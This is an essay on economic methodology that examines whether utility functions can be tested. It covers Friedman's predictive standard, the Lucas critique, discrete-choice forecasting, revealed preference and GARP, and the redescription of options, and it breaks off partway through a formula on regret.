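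That connection still depends on her reasons staying the same, which mentalism doesn't guarantee. Hausman lists stability over time and independence from context as separate assumptions of economic theory, and says there are many counterexamples to both. The assumptions are most reasonable in cases like buying a car, where people compare a short list of models over a few weeks. Even if a buyer really does rank those models, an insurer may learn very little from the ranking about which deductible the buyer will choose.

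## The view that prediction is the test, and the sceptics who say it is failed

An insurer forecasting which deductibles customers will choose next year needs a utility function that predicts choices outside the data it was fitted to, but doesn't need a theory of what preferences are. Many economists judge utility functions only by this predictive test, and think fitted functions do well enough to be useful. A smaller group accepts the test but says fitted functions have been failing it for sixty years for choices under risk.

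### The billiard player

The best-known statement of the test comes from Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He divides a theory into two parts. One is a language that works like a filing system. Its headings, such as "supply" and "demand", help an economist sort causes and can be useful, but they aren't true or false. The other part consists of claims about the world, which must yield predictions that are "not truistic" about things not yet observed, or not known to the person predicting. A prediction about 1906 therefore counts if the person making it hasn't seen the records. By this standard, "Ann maximises her utility" belongs to the language, while "Ann will value a one-in-four chance of $100 at $16" is a claim about the world.

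Such a claim can be good even if it describes nothing that goes on in anyone's head. Expert billiard players choose their shots as if they had worked out the angles from complicated formulas. They haven't, but the formulas still predict the shots, because a player who couldn't reach roughly the same result some other way wouldn't be an expert. Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage had already defended expected utility theory this way in 1948. *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) quotes a passage in which they hold that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that only the accuracy of the predictions matters.

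This standard is stricter than it sounds. Milton Friedman rejects a hypothesis if its predictions fail more often than those of a rival, so a utility function has to predict at least as well as its rivals. He also makes the conditions under which a theory works part of the theory. The formula for falling bodies gives about the right time for a ball dropped from a roof but a very inaccurate one for a feather, and anyone who uses it has to know the difference beforehand. If an economist fits Ann's coefficient to coin tosses, sees it fail for insurance, and only then says it was never meant to cover insurance, the economist has protected the theory by abandoning the test.

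The comparison with billiards is also weaker for Ann because she can misjudge coin tosses all her life and remain in the data. Bad billiards players don't become experts, and firms that stray too far from maximising their returns tend to go out of business. Starmer reports some evidence that markets correct consumers' behaviour too. People usually ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, but this gap tends to shrink in certain repeated auctions. There is much less evidence that markets lead people to maximise expected utility.

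Friedman and Savage had so little direct evidence for the theory that in 1952 they turned to the appeal of its axioms. They argued that people who accept a principle on reflection will tend not to violate it flagrantly. Starmer answers that Savage broke one of the axioms when he first faced a pair of choices from the French economist Maurice Allais. Savage changed an answer only after noticing the inconsistency.

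### Why a new policy needs a structural model

Utility functions are arguably most useful when a policy is about to change. In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that how much a forecaster needs to know depends on what is going to change.

Suppose Coke and Pepsi have always cost $1 a can, and Conor has always spent his $30 on 20 Cokes and 10 Pepsis. As long as prices stay the same, a forecaster can predict his purchases perfectly without a utility function, by assuming he will buy the same again. Now suppose the government puts a tax of $1 on each can of Coke. If Conor spends two thirds of his money on Coke whatever the prices, he will buy 10 Cokes and 10 Pepsis. If he always buys two Cokes for each Pepsi, he will buy 12 Cokes and 6 Pepsis. Both rules fit all his past purchases. To choose between them, the forecaster would need to have seen Conor respond to an earlier price change,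 and would have to assume that he treats a tax like any other price rise.

Heckman and Vytlacil list predicting the effects of untried policies as one of the three central tasks of economics. Economists can study an existing programme by comparing people with and without it, but they cannot do this for an untried one. Todd and Wolpin (2023) say that a structural forecast of an untried programme's effects depends critically on "structural invariance", which means that the part of the model the forecaster carries over must stay the same when the policy changes.

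Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned this idea against the big forecasting models of the 1970s. Lucas argued that a model can forecast the next few quarters very well and still be useless for comparing policies. The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside forces, ε is chance and θ is a set of fitted numbers. To compare policies, economists changed x and held θ fixed. But θ sums up people's decision rules, and people choose those rules partly by what they expect. A new policy that changes their expectations will change θ too.

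Lucas's easiest example is household spending. Suppose people spend a fraction k of what they regard as their lasting income and ignore temporary ups and downs. An observer who sees only total income and total spending will find that each extra dollar of income goes with extra spending of

k · L / (L + T)

where L is the variance of lasting income and T is the variance of temporary income. If k is 0.9, L is 3 and T is 1, that comes to about 68 cents. Now the government starts to hand out and withdraw temporary rebates, everyone knows that they are temporary, and T rises to 3. The figure falls to 45 cents, though nobody's taste for spending has changed. A forecaster who carried over the 68 cents would overstate the response by half. One who carried over k and worked out the new variances would get it right.

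The second forecaster succeeds only because people understand the policy. Lucas thought no model could forecast how people would respond to unannounced, case-by-case decisions. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast what citizens will do must tell them what the policy is.

This argument limits what we can prove by predicting held-out choices, which is like forecasting the next quarter. Lucas gave strong reasons to think that decision rules shift with policy, but he did not show that tastes stay fixed, so we are assuming that k stays at 0.9.

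### Scoring an option that doesn't exist yet

A café can't use a utility function for coffee, tea and water to predict whether Ann will buy its new lemonade. Daniel McFadden, an American economist, addressed this problem by assigning utility to an option's attributes instead of to the option as a whole. In *Interview with James Heckman*, Heckman credits McFadden and Richard Quandt with showing by example that economists could forecast demand for goods nobody had yet experienced.

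Suppose that commuters' choices between car and bus fit the score

V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.4 × dollars

so that an hour of travel is as bad as paying $7.50. In the simplest version of McFadden's model, the share of people who take an option is eⱽ for that option divided by the sum of eⱽ over all the options on offer. A city that plans a train can now work out its score.

| Option | Minutes | Cost | V | Share without train | Share with train |
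|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40 | $6 | −4.40 | 35% | 18% |
| Bus | 60 | $2 | −3.80 | 65% | 32% |
| Train | 35 | $4 | −3.35 | – | 50% |

Nobody has taken the train yet, but the model gives it half the commuters. McFadden made a real forecast of this kind for the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system before it opened. For such a forecast to work, a good deal has to stay fixed, or change in a way the forecaster can allow for:

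- Commuters must mind a minute on the train about as much as a minute on the bus.
- The attributes on the list must be the ones that matter. If people avoid the bus because it is crowded as well as slow, part of the weight on minutes is really about crowding, and the forecast for an uncrowded train will be off.
- Commuters must expect the train to take 35 minutes, or the forecaster must know what they expect instead.
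- The forecaster must know who has a car and who lives near a station.
- The people who choose next year must resemble the people in the data. A new line may attract new residents.
- The formula that turns scores into shares must still hold when there are three options instead of two.

Only the first of these is about whether tastes are stable. Any of the others can make a forecast fail even when nobody's preferences have changed.

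### Any set of choices gives an estimate

The sceptics concentrate on risk. In *Risky Curves*, Daniel Friedman, Isaac and colleagues (2014) agree with Milton Friedman that a theory must predict better than its known alternatives. They report "no convincing victories over naïve alternatives", and say that risk-aversion coefficients show remarkably little stability outside the context in which researchers fitted them. They still accept the logic of expected utility theory, and even its advice for a sufficiently simple world.

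In *Risky Curves*, an earlier set of lecture slides, Sunder and Friedman (2010) begin with how researchers estimate a coefficient. Researchers put a person's choices into an algorithm, which returns the curve that fits best. The algorithm would also return a curve for somebody who chose by rolling dice, so getting an estimate is no evidence that the person has a utility curve.

The slides then go through successively weaker versions of the hypothesis. The first is that one curve might fit everybody. People turn out to differ, so perhaps there are a few types, like blood groups, or a curve that depends on age, sex and wealth. If that fails too, each person may have a private curve, and if the private curves shift, each person may have a different curve for each context. With 100 people and 10 contexts, that makes 1,000 curves. The only option left after that is a new curve for every act of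 choice, which means economists are "attributing choices to themselves". This last version is circular in just the way Joan Robinson complained of. The earlier ones are ordinary hypotheses, and the sceptics say the evidence contradicts each of them.

In *Risky Curves*, Friedman and Sunder (2011) use naive extrapolation, the rule that people will go on doing what they did before, as the benchmark the theory must beat. If a group's coefficients have the same distribution on Tuesday as on Monday, the theory has predicted no better than someone who guessed, without fitting a curve, that Tuesday's choices would resemble Monday's.

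Some of the studies they review are fairly encouraging. In 1955 Ward Edwards predicted five students' choices between bets far better than chance, though he relied mainly on curves for how the students judged probabilities. Their utility curves were close to straight lines. In a 2011 study, Nathaniel Wilcox had 80 people make 100 risky choices a day for three days, fitted models to two thirds of the data and predicted the rest. Adjusting for the range of the prizes improved the predictions, but Wilcox had not yet shown that the best model could beat naive extrapolation or work well in a different task. Elsewhere, Friedman and Sunder found that some people look cautious in one task and reckless in another.

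They also admit that researchers had only recently begun to concentrate on prediction outside the sample. This matters for how we read "no convincing victories", because a theory can't have many successes when few tests have been run. Naive extrapolation is a serious rival when people face familiar choices, but it can't produce a forecast for the new train, because there is no past behaviour to extrapolate. A fair rival there would be a forecast based on the share that trains took in a similar city.

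### Six parameters and a fluid with negative mass

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any finite set of choices, so a close fit may only reflect flexibility. Friedman and colleagues criticise prospect theory for this. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The sceptics count one parameter for the position of that point and at least three for the curve around it, which set how much steeper it is for losses, how it bends for gains and how it bends for losses. On its own, this curve implies that people would refuse even moderately subsidised insurance, so the theory adds a second curve that turns probabilities into decision weights. The second curve typically has two more parameters, which brings the total to at least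 six, compared with one for the curve for Ann's coin toss.

Statisticians can penalise a model for its parameters. The Akaike criterion scores each model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices. Lower scores are better. Going from one parameter to six adds 10 to the score, so the larger model has to make the observed choices more than e⁵, or about 148, times as probable to score better. Friedman and colleagues say that with a penalty of this kind, the best-scoring model is often a one-parameter version of expected utility, or plain expected value, which has no parameters.

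I think the number of free parameters proves less than the sceptics suggest. A researcher who fits six parameters to one set of choices and then keeps them fixed has no free parameters when predicting the next set. Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur tried this in 2012, in a study that the sceptics cite. They fitted prospect theory to each person's choices, and it predicted the same person's choices a week later better than expected value or several simple rules did. The new choices were of the same kind as the old ones, so the study didn't test whether the fitted parameters transfer to other contexts.

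The predictions of theories in this family can also fail. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin removed a free parameter from prospect theory by tying the reference point to what people expect. Friedman and colleagues report that Lukas Wenner derived and tested a strange implication of this model. A shopper should be less likely to buy at a given price if it is at the low end of the range she expected than if it is at the high end. In Wenner's experiment, the opposite reaction was far more common.

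The sceptics' favourite comparison is with phlogiston, an invisible fluid that early chemists thought burning things released. It seemed to explain why charcoal leaves so little ash. But mercury turns into a powder that weighs more than the metal did, so phlogiston apparently had positive mass in charcoal and negative mass in mercury. Chemists could still account for the data by allowing its mass to differ between substances. They gave up phlogiston only after Antoine Lavoisier produced a better theory in the 1780s, and some older chemists never did.

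A risk-aversion coefficient that takes a new value in every task is a lot like a mass that changes with the substance. The comparison doesn't work as well for utility functions in general, because someone can apply the commuters' weights on minutes and dollars to a new train and make a prediction that turns out wrong. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the sceptics have no equivalent of Lavoisier's theory, and they offer an interim approach.

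### Explaining caution by a bill

The interim approach is to look for the curve in people's circumstances, which researchers can often observe. Friedman and Sunder distinguish a gamble's gross payoff, the stated prize, from its net payoff, the resulting change in what the person can buy. They assume that people choose the gamble with the highest average net payoff.

Suppose Ann has a bill of z dollars due tonight and pays a penalty of a for every dollar she falls short. If she gets x dollars, her net payoff is x − z when she can cover the bill and (1 + a)(x − z) when she can't. If the bill is $40 and the penalty is 50 cents on the dollar, winning $100 on the coin toss leaves her with $60, and winning nothing leaves her $60 down, counting the penalty. Her average payoff is zero, the same as her payoff from a sure $40, so she values the toss at $40 even though she doesn't dislike risk.

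This gives a third explanation of Ann's one answer, alongside the two curves that fitted it equally well, and the three come apart elsewhere.

| What Ann is asked to price | Power curve | Exponential curve | Bill and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-four chance of $100 | $16 | $18 | $20 |
| Coin toss for $1,000 or nothing | $400 | $84 | $490 |
| Coin toss for $100, after she has paid the bill | $40 | $40 | $50 |

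The last row is the most useful, because an economist can find out whether Ann has paid.

Circumstances can make people look reckless too. When deposit insurance covered part of the losses of American savings and loan banks in the 1980s, some gambles with a negative average return became profitable for the banks. Friedman and Sunder also predict that homeowners with larger mortgages will carry more life insurance and less optional fire insurance.

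Friedman and Sunder even take on the puzzle that led Daniel Bernoulli to propose a curved utility function in 1738. A game pays 2ⁿ rubles with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every whole number n from 1 up. Each possible prize adds one ruble to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less the more you have. Friedman and Sunder reply that nobody could pay the biggest prizes. If the other side can pay no more than a million rubles, the game is worth less than 20 rubles even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

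This approach could also become circular, because an economist who can't find a bill can always suppose that Ann has one. It improves on a fitted curve only if researchers look up people's obligations before they see their choices. It also has trouble explaining small bets. By Friedman and Sunder's own estimate, gaining or losing $1,000 today changes a person's daily spending over a lifetime by only a few nickels. People with savings or easy credit should therefore value Ann's coin toss at almost exactly $50, and if they still say $40, their circumstances don't explain why.

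The sceptics also suggest measuring risk by expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. That can't help with this toss, because Ann never loses anything. And if people mind losses more than they value equal gains, prospect theory was right about something important.

### Preferences constructed on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have another explanation for unstable coefficients. They argue that people often have no ready-made preference for a researcher to measure, and construct one when they have to answer.

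Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment they published in 1971, with pairs of bets like this one. The first bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The second gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, so no utility function fits both answers if both reflect the same utilities. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds.

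On this view, Ann's coefficient is 0.24 partly because someone asked her for a price. Friedman and Sunder cite supporting evidence from Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström. Estimated coefficients moved towards zero when the experimenters displayed each bet's average payoff, which people could have worked out for themselves.

Choices can be predictable even if people construct their preferences when asked. If asking for prices reliably favours long shots, an economist can correct for it, though the correction comes from a theory of how questions affect answers, not from the utility function. The thesis that preferences are constructed is also more plausible for unfamiliar choices than for familiar ones. Ann has ordered coffee hundreds of times and probably doesn't work out her taste for it afresh at the counter. Commuters know what an hour on a bus is like. Few people have ever priced a 33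 per cent chance of $16. This may partly explain why McFadden's followers and *Risky Curves* differ so much on whether fitted utilities work well.

### Findings that would embarrass each side

Sunder and Friedman say that curved utility functions would be vindicated if they were consistent for each individual and successfully predicted choices in new tasks and contexts. An insurer could test this by estimating coefficients from a thousand customers' choices between coin-toss bets, fixing them, and predicting which deductible each customer will choose. If the predictions beat both "everyone picks the most popular deductible" and "everyone picks the cheapest policy on average", that would be the kind of convincing success the sceptics say they have never seen. A few more such successes in different areas of life would be very hard for them to explain away.

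Defenders of structural models should worry if their forecasts for new policies and new options were repeatedly less accurate than crude ones, such as a figure borrowed from a similar city. They could always reply that people's beliefs had changed, or that the case lay outside the theory's domain. They can address the first possibility by asking people, before the policy starts, what they expect. Under Milton Friedman's own rule, the second reply is valid only if they specified the domain beforehand.

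Lichtenstein and Slovic's thesis would be doubtful if prices, choices and real purchases all gave the same coefficients for bets people had never seen before. The bill-and-penalty account would also be doubtful if Ann paid her bill and still valued the coin toss at $40.

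## Can choices count against utility maximisation?

The circularity objection would be decisive if every possible set of choices fitted some utility function. Every set does fit a function that gives all options the same number, because someone who is indifferent between all the options maximises utility whatever they choose. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that economists therefore add an assumption, usually that people prefer more of a good to less. With that assumption, some sets of purchases fit no utility function.

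### A shopper who contradicts herself

On Monday rice costs $2 a kilo and beans cost $1. Nina has $10 and buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and with another $10 she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans.

Tuesday's bundle would have cost only $8 on Monday. Nina could have bought it and spent the other $2 on more of both goods, so if she maximises a utility function that rises with quantity, Monday's bundle must have more utility than Tuesday's. But Monday's bundle would have cost $8 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's bundle must have more utility than Monday's, and no function can give each bundle more utility than the other.

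Economists say one bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost the same or less. If the other cost less, the preference is strict.

Revealed preference can also be indirect. Suppose Nina spends $2 a week on fruit. One week she buys a kilo of apples for $2 when pears cost $1 a kilo. The next week she buys a kilo of pears for $2 when plums cost $1, and the week after that a kilo of plums for $2 when apples cost $1. Each week the third fruit costs $3 a kilo. No two of these choices contradict each other, but together they rank apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above apples.

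The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles of any length. If bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B, directly or through a chain of other purchases, then B must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to A.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity satisfies GARP, because otherwise some bundle would have more utility than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function that rises with quantity fits all of them.

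To build the function, we look for two numbers for each purchase t. One is the utility uₜ of the bundle, and the other is a positive number λₜ for how much utility an extra dollar adds. For every pair of purchases s and t, they have to satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ · (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices)

If bundle s would have been cheaper than the one Nina bought, the bracket is negative, so s must have less utility. For her rice and beans, the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

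Now suppose that on Tuesday she had bought 8 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. This also costs $10, but it would have cost $17 on Monday. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 7λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and we can satisfy them with u₁ = 0, u₂ = 2 and both λs equal to 1. Afriat's function gives each bundle the lowest value of uₜ + λₜ · (its cost at t's prices − what she spent). For r kilos of rice and b of beans, that is

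U(r, b) = min{2r + b − 10, r + 2b − 8}

Both purchases maximise U. On Monday, 2r + b can't exceed 10, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 0, and the one she bought has exactly 0. On Tuesday, r + 2b can't exceed 10, so the highest utility she can get is 2, and the bundle she bought has a utility of 2.

In Nina's original case, we had four adjustable numbers and still couldn't fit her two purchases. So the number of free parameters, which the sceptics held against prospect theory, is a poor guide to whether a model can fail.

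A finite list of purchases at fixed prices can refute utility maximisation, but it can't separately refute the textbook assumption about the shape of indifference curves, whose justification Samuelson thought circular. Afriat's function always has that shape, in the weak sense that as people get more of one good, they never become willing to give up more of another for an extra unit of it. So whenever any increasing utility function fits the purchases, one with the textbook shape fits too.

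### Measuring a failure

Few people satisfy GARP over dozens of purchases, so economists also measure how close people come to satisfying it. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. We choose a fraction e and count the bundle a shopper bought as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e that leaves no contradictions.

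Each time Nina spent $10 on one bundle, the other would have cost $8. For any e above 0.8, her choices still imply that each bundle is strictly preferred to the other. At 0.8, the allowance is exactly $8, so her choices imply only that each is at least as good as the other. We can then give them equal utility, so her index is 0.8. We can think of her as someone who maximises utility but may waste up to a fifth of her money. A trader could make $4 in all by buying each bundle on the day it cost $8 and selling it to her on the day she would pay $10.

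The index depends on the worst contradiction, so someone who makes one expensive mistake can score lower than someone who makes twenty cheap ones. There is also no natural cutoff for being close enough to utility maximisation, although many researchers use 0.95, which the economist Hal Varian suggested.

### A shopper who picks at random

Suppose a shopper spends all $10 each day but picks a bundle on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely. She fails GARP only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on rice on Monday, when rice is expensive, and more than two thirds on beans on Tuesday, when beans are expensive. Each has a one in three chance, so she fails only one time in nine. Passing is therefore very weak evidence of utility maximisation here. Even with random choices, her efficiency index averages about 0.98.

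In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by the chance that a random chooser fails it, which here is 1/9. The power depends on how the budget lines cross. If prices had stayed the same and Nina's budget had doubled, the lines wouldn't have crossed, and nobody could have failed.

When people pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or "almost anything goes", as Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, put it. They addressed this in a national survey of Spanish consumers with a measure of predictive success from the game theorist Reinhard Selten:

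predictive success = share of people who pass − share of possible choices that would pass

The measure runs from −1 to 1. If 95 per cent of real shoppers passed on Nina's two budget lines, where 89 per cent of possible choices pass, the theory would score only 0.06. If 85 per cent passed, it would score below zero, because shoppers would be failing more often than if they chose at random.

A high pass rate can therefore reflect a weak test rather than utility maximisation. Aguiar and Serrano (2018), in *Cardinal Revealed Preference, Price-Dependent Utility, and Consistent Binary Choice*, note that few people usually pass when prices vary a lot, as in experiments and supermarket records. When most people pass, as in household surveys, Aguiar and Serrano attribute the result to prices that barely vary, and put the test's predictive power close to zero.

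A pass rate counts only perfect fits, but most models of choice fit only approximately. Researchers who study a model's restrictiveness therefore ask how closely it can approximate behaviour in general, including behaviour that nobody has shown. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, cite recent work on this by Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang. One way to measure restrictiveness is to generate artificial choices, fit the model to them and see how large the errors are. If the errors are small whatever the choices, a close fit to real people's choices is no evidence for the model. The random shopper's average index of 0.98 suggests that a close fit on Nina's two budget lines would be weak evidence for the same reason.

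### Dutch households and Chinese supermarkets

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a much more demanding test. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, dividing points between a blue account and a red one. The computer picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. The budget lines varied from round to round, so adding a point to one account might mean giving up two or three points in the other. The researchers paid each person for one round, at €0.25 a point.

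The participants' efficiency index averaged 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, whose index averaged 0.659. All the simulated people violated GARP at least once, so the power of the test was essentially one. Among the real participants, 22.8 per cent had no violations and 45.2 per cent had an index above 0.95.

On Selten's measure, the perfect passes score about 0.23, nearly four times the score of the imaginary 95 per cent on Nina's two lines. This is good evidence that people don't choose at random, but also evidence that more than three quarters of them don't maximise utility exactly.

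Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, obtained two years of purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They totalled each customer's meat and vegetable purchases by month, which gave 24 budget lines per person. The average index was 0.946, and 15.5 per cent of customers had no violations. Only 6.2 per cent of simulated customers choosing at random on the same budget lines scored above 0.9.

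But random choice is a weak benchmark, because even someone who ignores prices and always spends about 60 per cent of the money on meat is far from random. Chen and colleagues therefore used a second benchmark, in which they kept each customer's own spending shares but shuffled them between months. They called someone an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled versions did as well as the real one. Only 22.7 per cent of the customers qualified, compared with 77.1 per cent when the same people took a laboratory test like the Dutch one.

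With a cutoff of 1 per cent, only 5.2 per cent of the supermarket customers qualified, far fewer than the 15.5 per cent who had perfect records. So for most customers with perfect records, shuffling their purchases often produced an equally good record. However, this benchmark can also be unfair. Conor, who spends two thirds of his money on Coke whatever the prices, maximises a utility function exactly but would still fail, because shuffling identical shares changes nothing.

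### When there are many goods

Nina chose between two goods, but a real shopper chooses among thousands. It may seem harder to stay consistent with so many goods to keep track of, and for a real person it may well be. But Crawford and Tian proved that GARP excludes a smaller and smaller share of the possible choices as goods are added. For a fixed number of purchases, the share that passes is at least

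1 − C · e^(−cK)

where K is the number of goods, C depends on the number of purchases and c depends on how prices vary. The share approaches 1 exponentially fast.

To see why, suppose Nina can choose among more goods. Half of them cost $2 a kilo on Monday and $1 on Tuesday, and the other half cost $1 on Monday and $2 on Tuesday. She still contradicts herself only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on that day's more expensive half on both days. A random shopper often spends that unevenly when there are two goods, but with twenty her spending usually spreads out, so the more expensive half gets close to half of the money.

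| Number of goods | Chance of spending over two thirds on the dear half, on one day | Chance of failing GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 14% | 1 in 48 |
| 20 | 6% | about 1 in 240 |

The result holds only if the prices of the extra goods also vary. If we add only goods that cost the same on both days, her chance of failing stays at one in nine.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation like that in the grocery records of 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases, more than 90 per cent of possible choices passed once there were nine goods. Even with fifty purchases, 95 per cent passed once there were twenty goods. They also extended the Dutch design, which random choosers always failed with two accounts, and found that 60 per cent of possible choices would pass with 25 budgets and twenty goods.

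Economists can make the test stricter by assuming that goods fall into groups and that people's tastes within a group don't depend on what they buy outside it. In a simulation with 24 goods and ten purchases, almost everything passed without this assumption. With three groups of eight goods, at most 73 per cent passed, and with six groups of four, at most 7 per cent did. Chen and colleagues needed an assumption like this to study meat and vegetables separately from everything else their customers bought. But a failure may then mean only that the economist has grouped the goods wrongly.

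### What follows from a failure

Even with the right groups, a failure doesn't prove that someone has no stable preferences. People misclick, and their tastes change. The customers in China shifted towards vegetables in spring, so combining spring and winter purchases can create contradictions that neither season has alone. An economist could treat spring vegetables as a different good, but someone free to redescribe the options this way could remove any contradiction.

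Goods that come only in whole units cause a different problem. Suppose Nina has $3 and wants exactly one snack. When an apple costs $3 and a pear $2, she buys the apple. When the prices swap, she buys the pear. Her choices violate GARP, but she may like apples and pears equally and have no use for the change. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a result showing that this problem disappears if she can spend the change on a divisible good she values.

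A theory that most people violate may still help predict what they do. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) used an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 people satisfied GARP throughout. The researchers further trained a general forecasting model on artificial shoppers whose choices never violated GARP, then gave it each real person's first 35 choices and had it predict the ones that followed. The extra training reduced its errors by 31 per cent when it predicted one choice ahead, and by 17 to 18 per cent over five to fifteen choices. Some of this improvement may have come from the model learning how budgets work rather than from GARP itself.

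### What follows from a pass

If someone passes a powerful test, some increasing utility function fits their choices on those menus, though the function may be strange. In the Dutch experiment, a person who put every point in the blue account would have a perfect index, because the function "points in blue" fits. Yet the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever a menu offered more points in red than in blue, this person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. Choi and colleagues checked for such choices by adding a copy of each person's data with the accounts swapped, and the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

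It is also unclear how well consistency in one setting predicts consistency in another. Choi and colleagues found that a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and they took this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. But Chen and colleagues found no correlation between their customers' scores in the laboratory and in the supermarket. One possible reason is that the supermarket scores are too noisy. When Chen and colleagues compared the same shoppers' scores across different pairs of years, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19, so a strong correlation with anything else was unlikely. Noise may not be the only reason, since consistency was associated with different factors in each setting. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not detectably so in the laboratory.

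Finally, passing doesn't determine which function to use. In the version where Nina bought 8 kilos of rice and 1 of beans on Tuesday, we set u₂ to 2, but 4 also satisfies Afriat's inequalities. If both goods now cost $1 a kilo and she has $10, the function with u₂ = 2 predicts 6 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, while the one with u₂ = 4 predicts 7 and 3.

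## What counts as the same option?

Nina contradicted herself over rice and beans only because we treated Monday's rice and Tuesday's rice as the same good. If she was feeding friends on Monday, an economist could list "rice for guests" and "rice for one" as separate goods, and her two purchases would no longer conflict. Every consistency test, including GARP, requires someone to decide when options on different menus are the same. An economist who decides this after seeing the choices can make any set of choices look consistent.

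### The last apple

At a dinner party, a guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks one of the weakest conditions in the theory of choice, which is that if you take x and reject y from a small menu, you shouldn't take y from a larger menu that still has x on it. Here x is having no apple and y is having one.

In Sen's example, a polite guest declines the last apple but takes an apple when another is left for somebody else. We can remove the contradiction by treating "the last apple" and "an apple that leaves one for somebody else" as different options. The guest ranks the apple that leaves one above nothing, and nothing above the last apple, which fits both choices. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside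 them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) compares the apple with an older puzzle from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner orders fish from a menu of steak and fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak, because he thinks that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails and that only good restaurants can cook a steak well.

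We can't describe what the guest cares about without mentioning the rest of the basket. The diner just wants a good steak, and the longer menu is evidence about the kitchen. If a good steak has a utility of 10, a bad one 0 and the fish 6, the diner orders steak when the chance of a good one is above 60 per cent. Seeing frog's legs on the menu might raise that chance from 50 to 80 per cent. A friend's recommendation should then have the same effect, even if the menu stays short. Praise for the apples wouldn't persuade the polite guest to take the last one, but hearing about a full bowl in the host's kitchen might.

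### Writing regret into the outcomes

Redescribing the options can also reconcile expected utility theory with the choices that Allais made famous. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, work through a version that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979. Most people took a sure $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but most also took a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

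If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who makes both choices must satisfy

u(3,000) > 0.8 · u(4,000)

0.25 · u(3,000) < 0.2 · u(4,000)

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives the exact opposite of the first, so no utility function for money fits both choices.

Now suppose that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a sure $3,000. We can treat $0 with regret and $0 without regret as different outcomes, with utilities of −20 and 0. If $4,000 has a utility of 100 and $3,000 has 78, the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 80 − 4 = 76, which is less than 78. In the second pair nothing is certain, so there is no regret. The 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is then worth 20, which is more than the 19.5 for the 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

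Unfortunately, the same trick would have worked if people had made the opposite choice in both pairs. We would have said that people are proud of having turned down a sure thing, set the special $0 at +20, and raised $3,000 to 82. The risky option would then have the higher expected utility in the first pair (84 to 82), and the chance of $3,000 would have the higher expected utility in the second (20.5 to 20).

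A formula for regret leaves less freedom. In one that David Bell proposed in 1982, the utility of getting y dollars when the other gamble would have paid z is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z))

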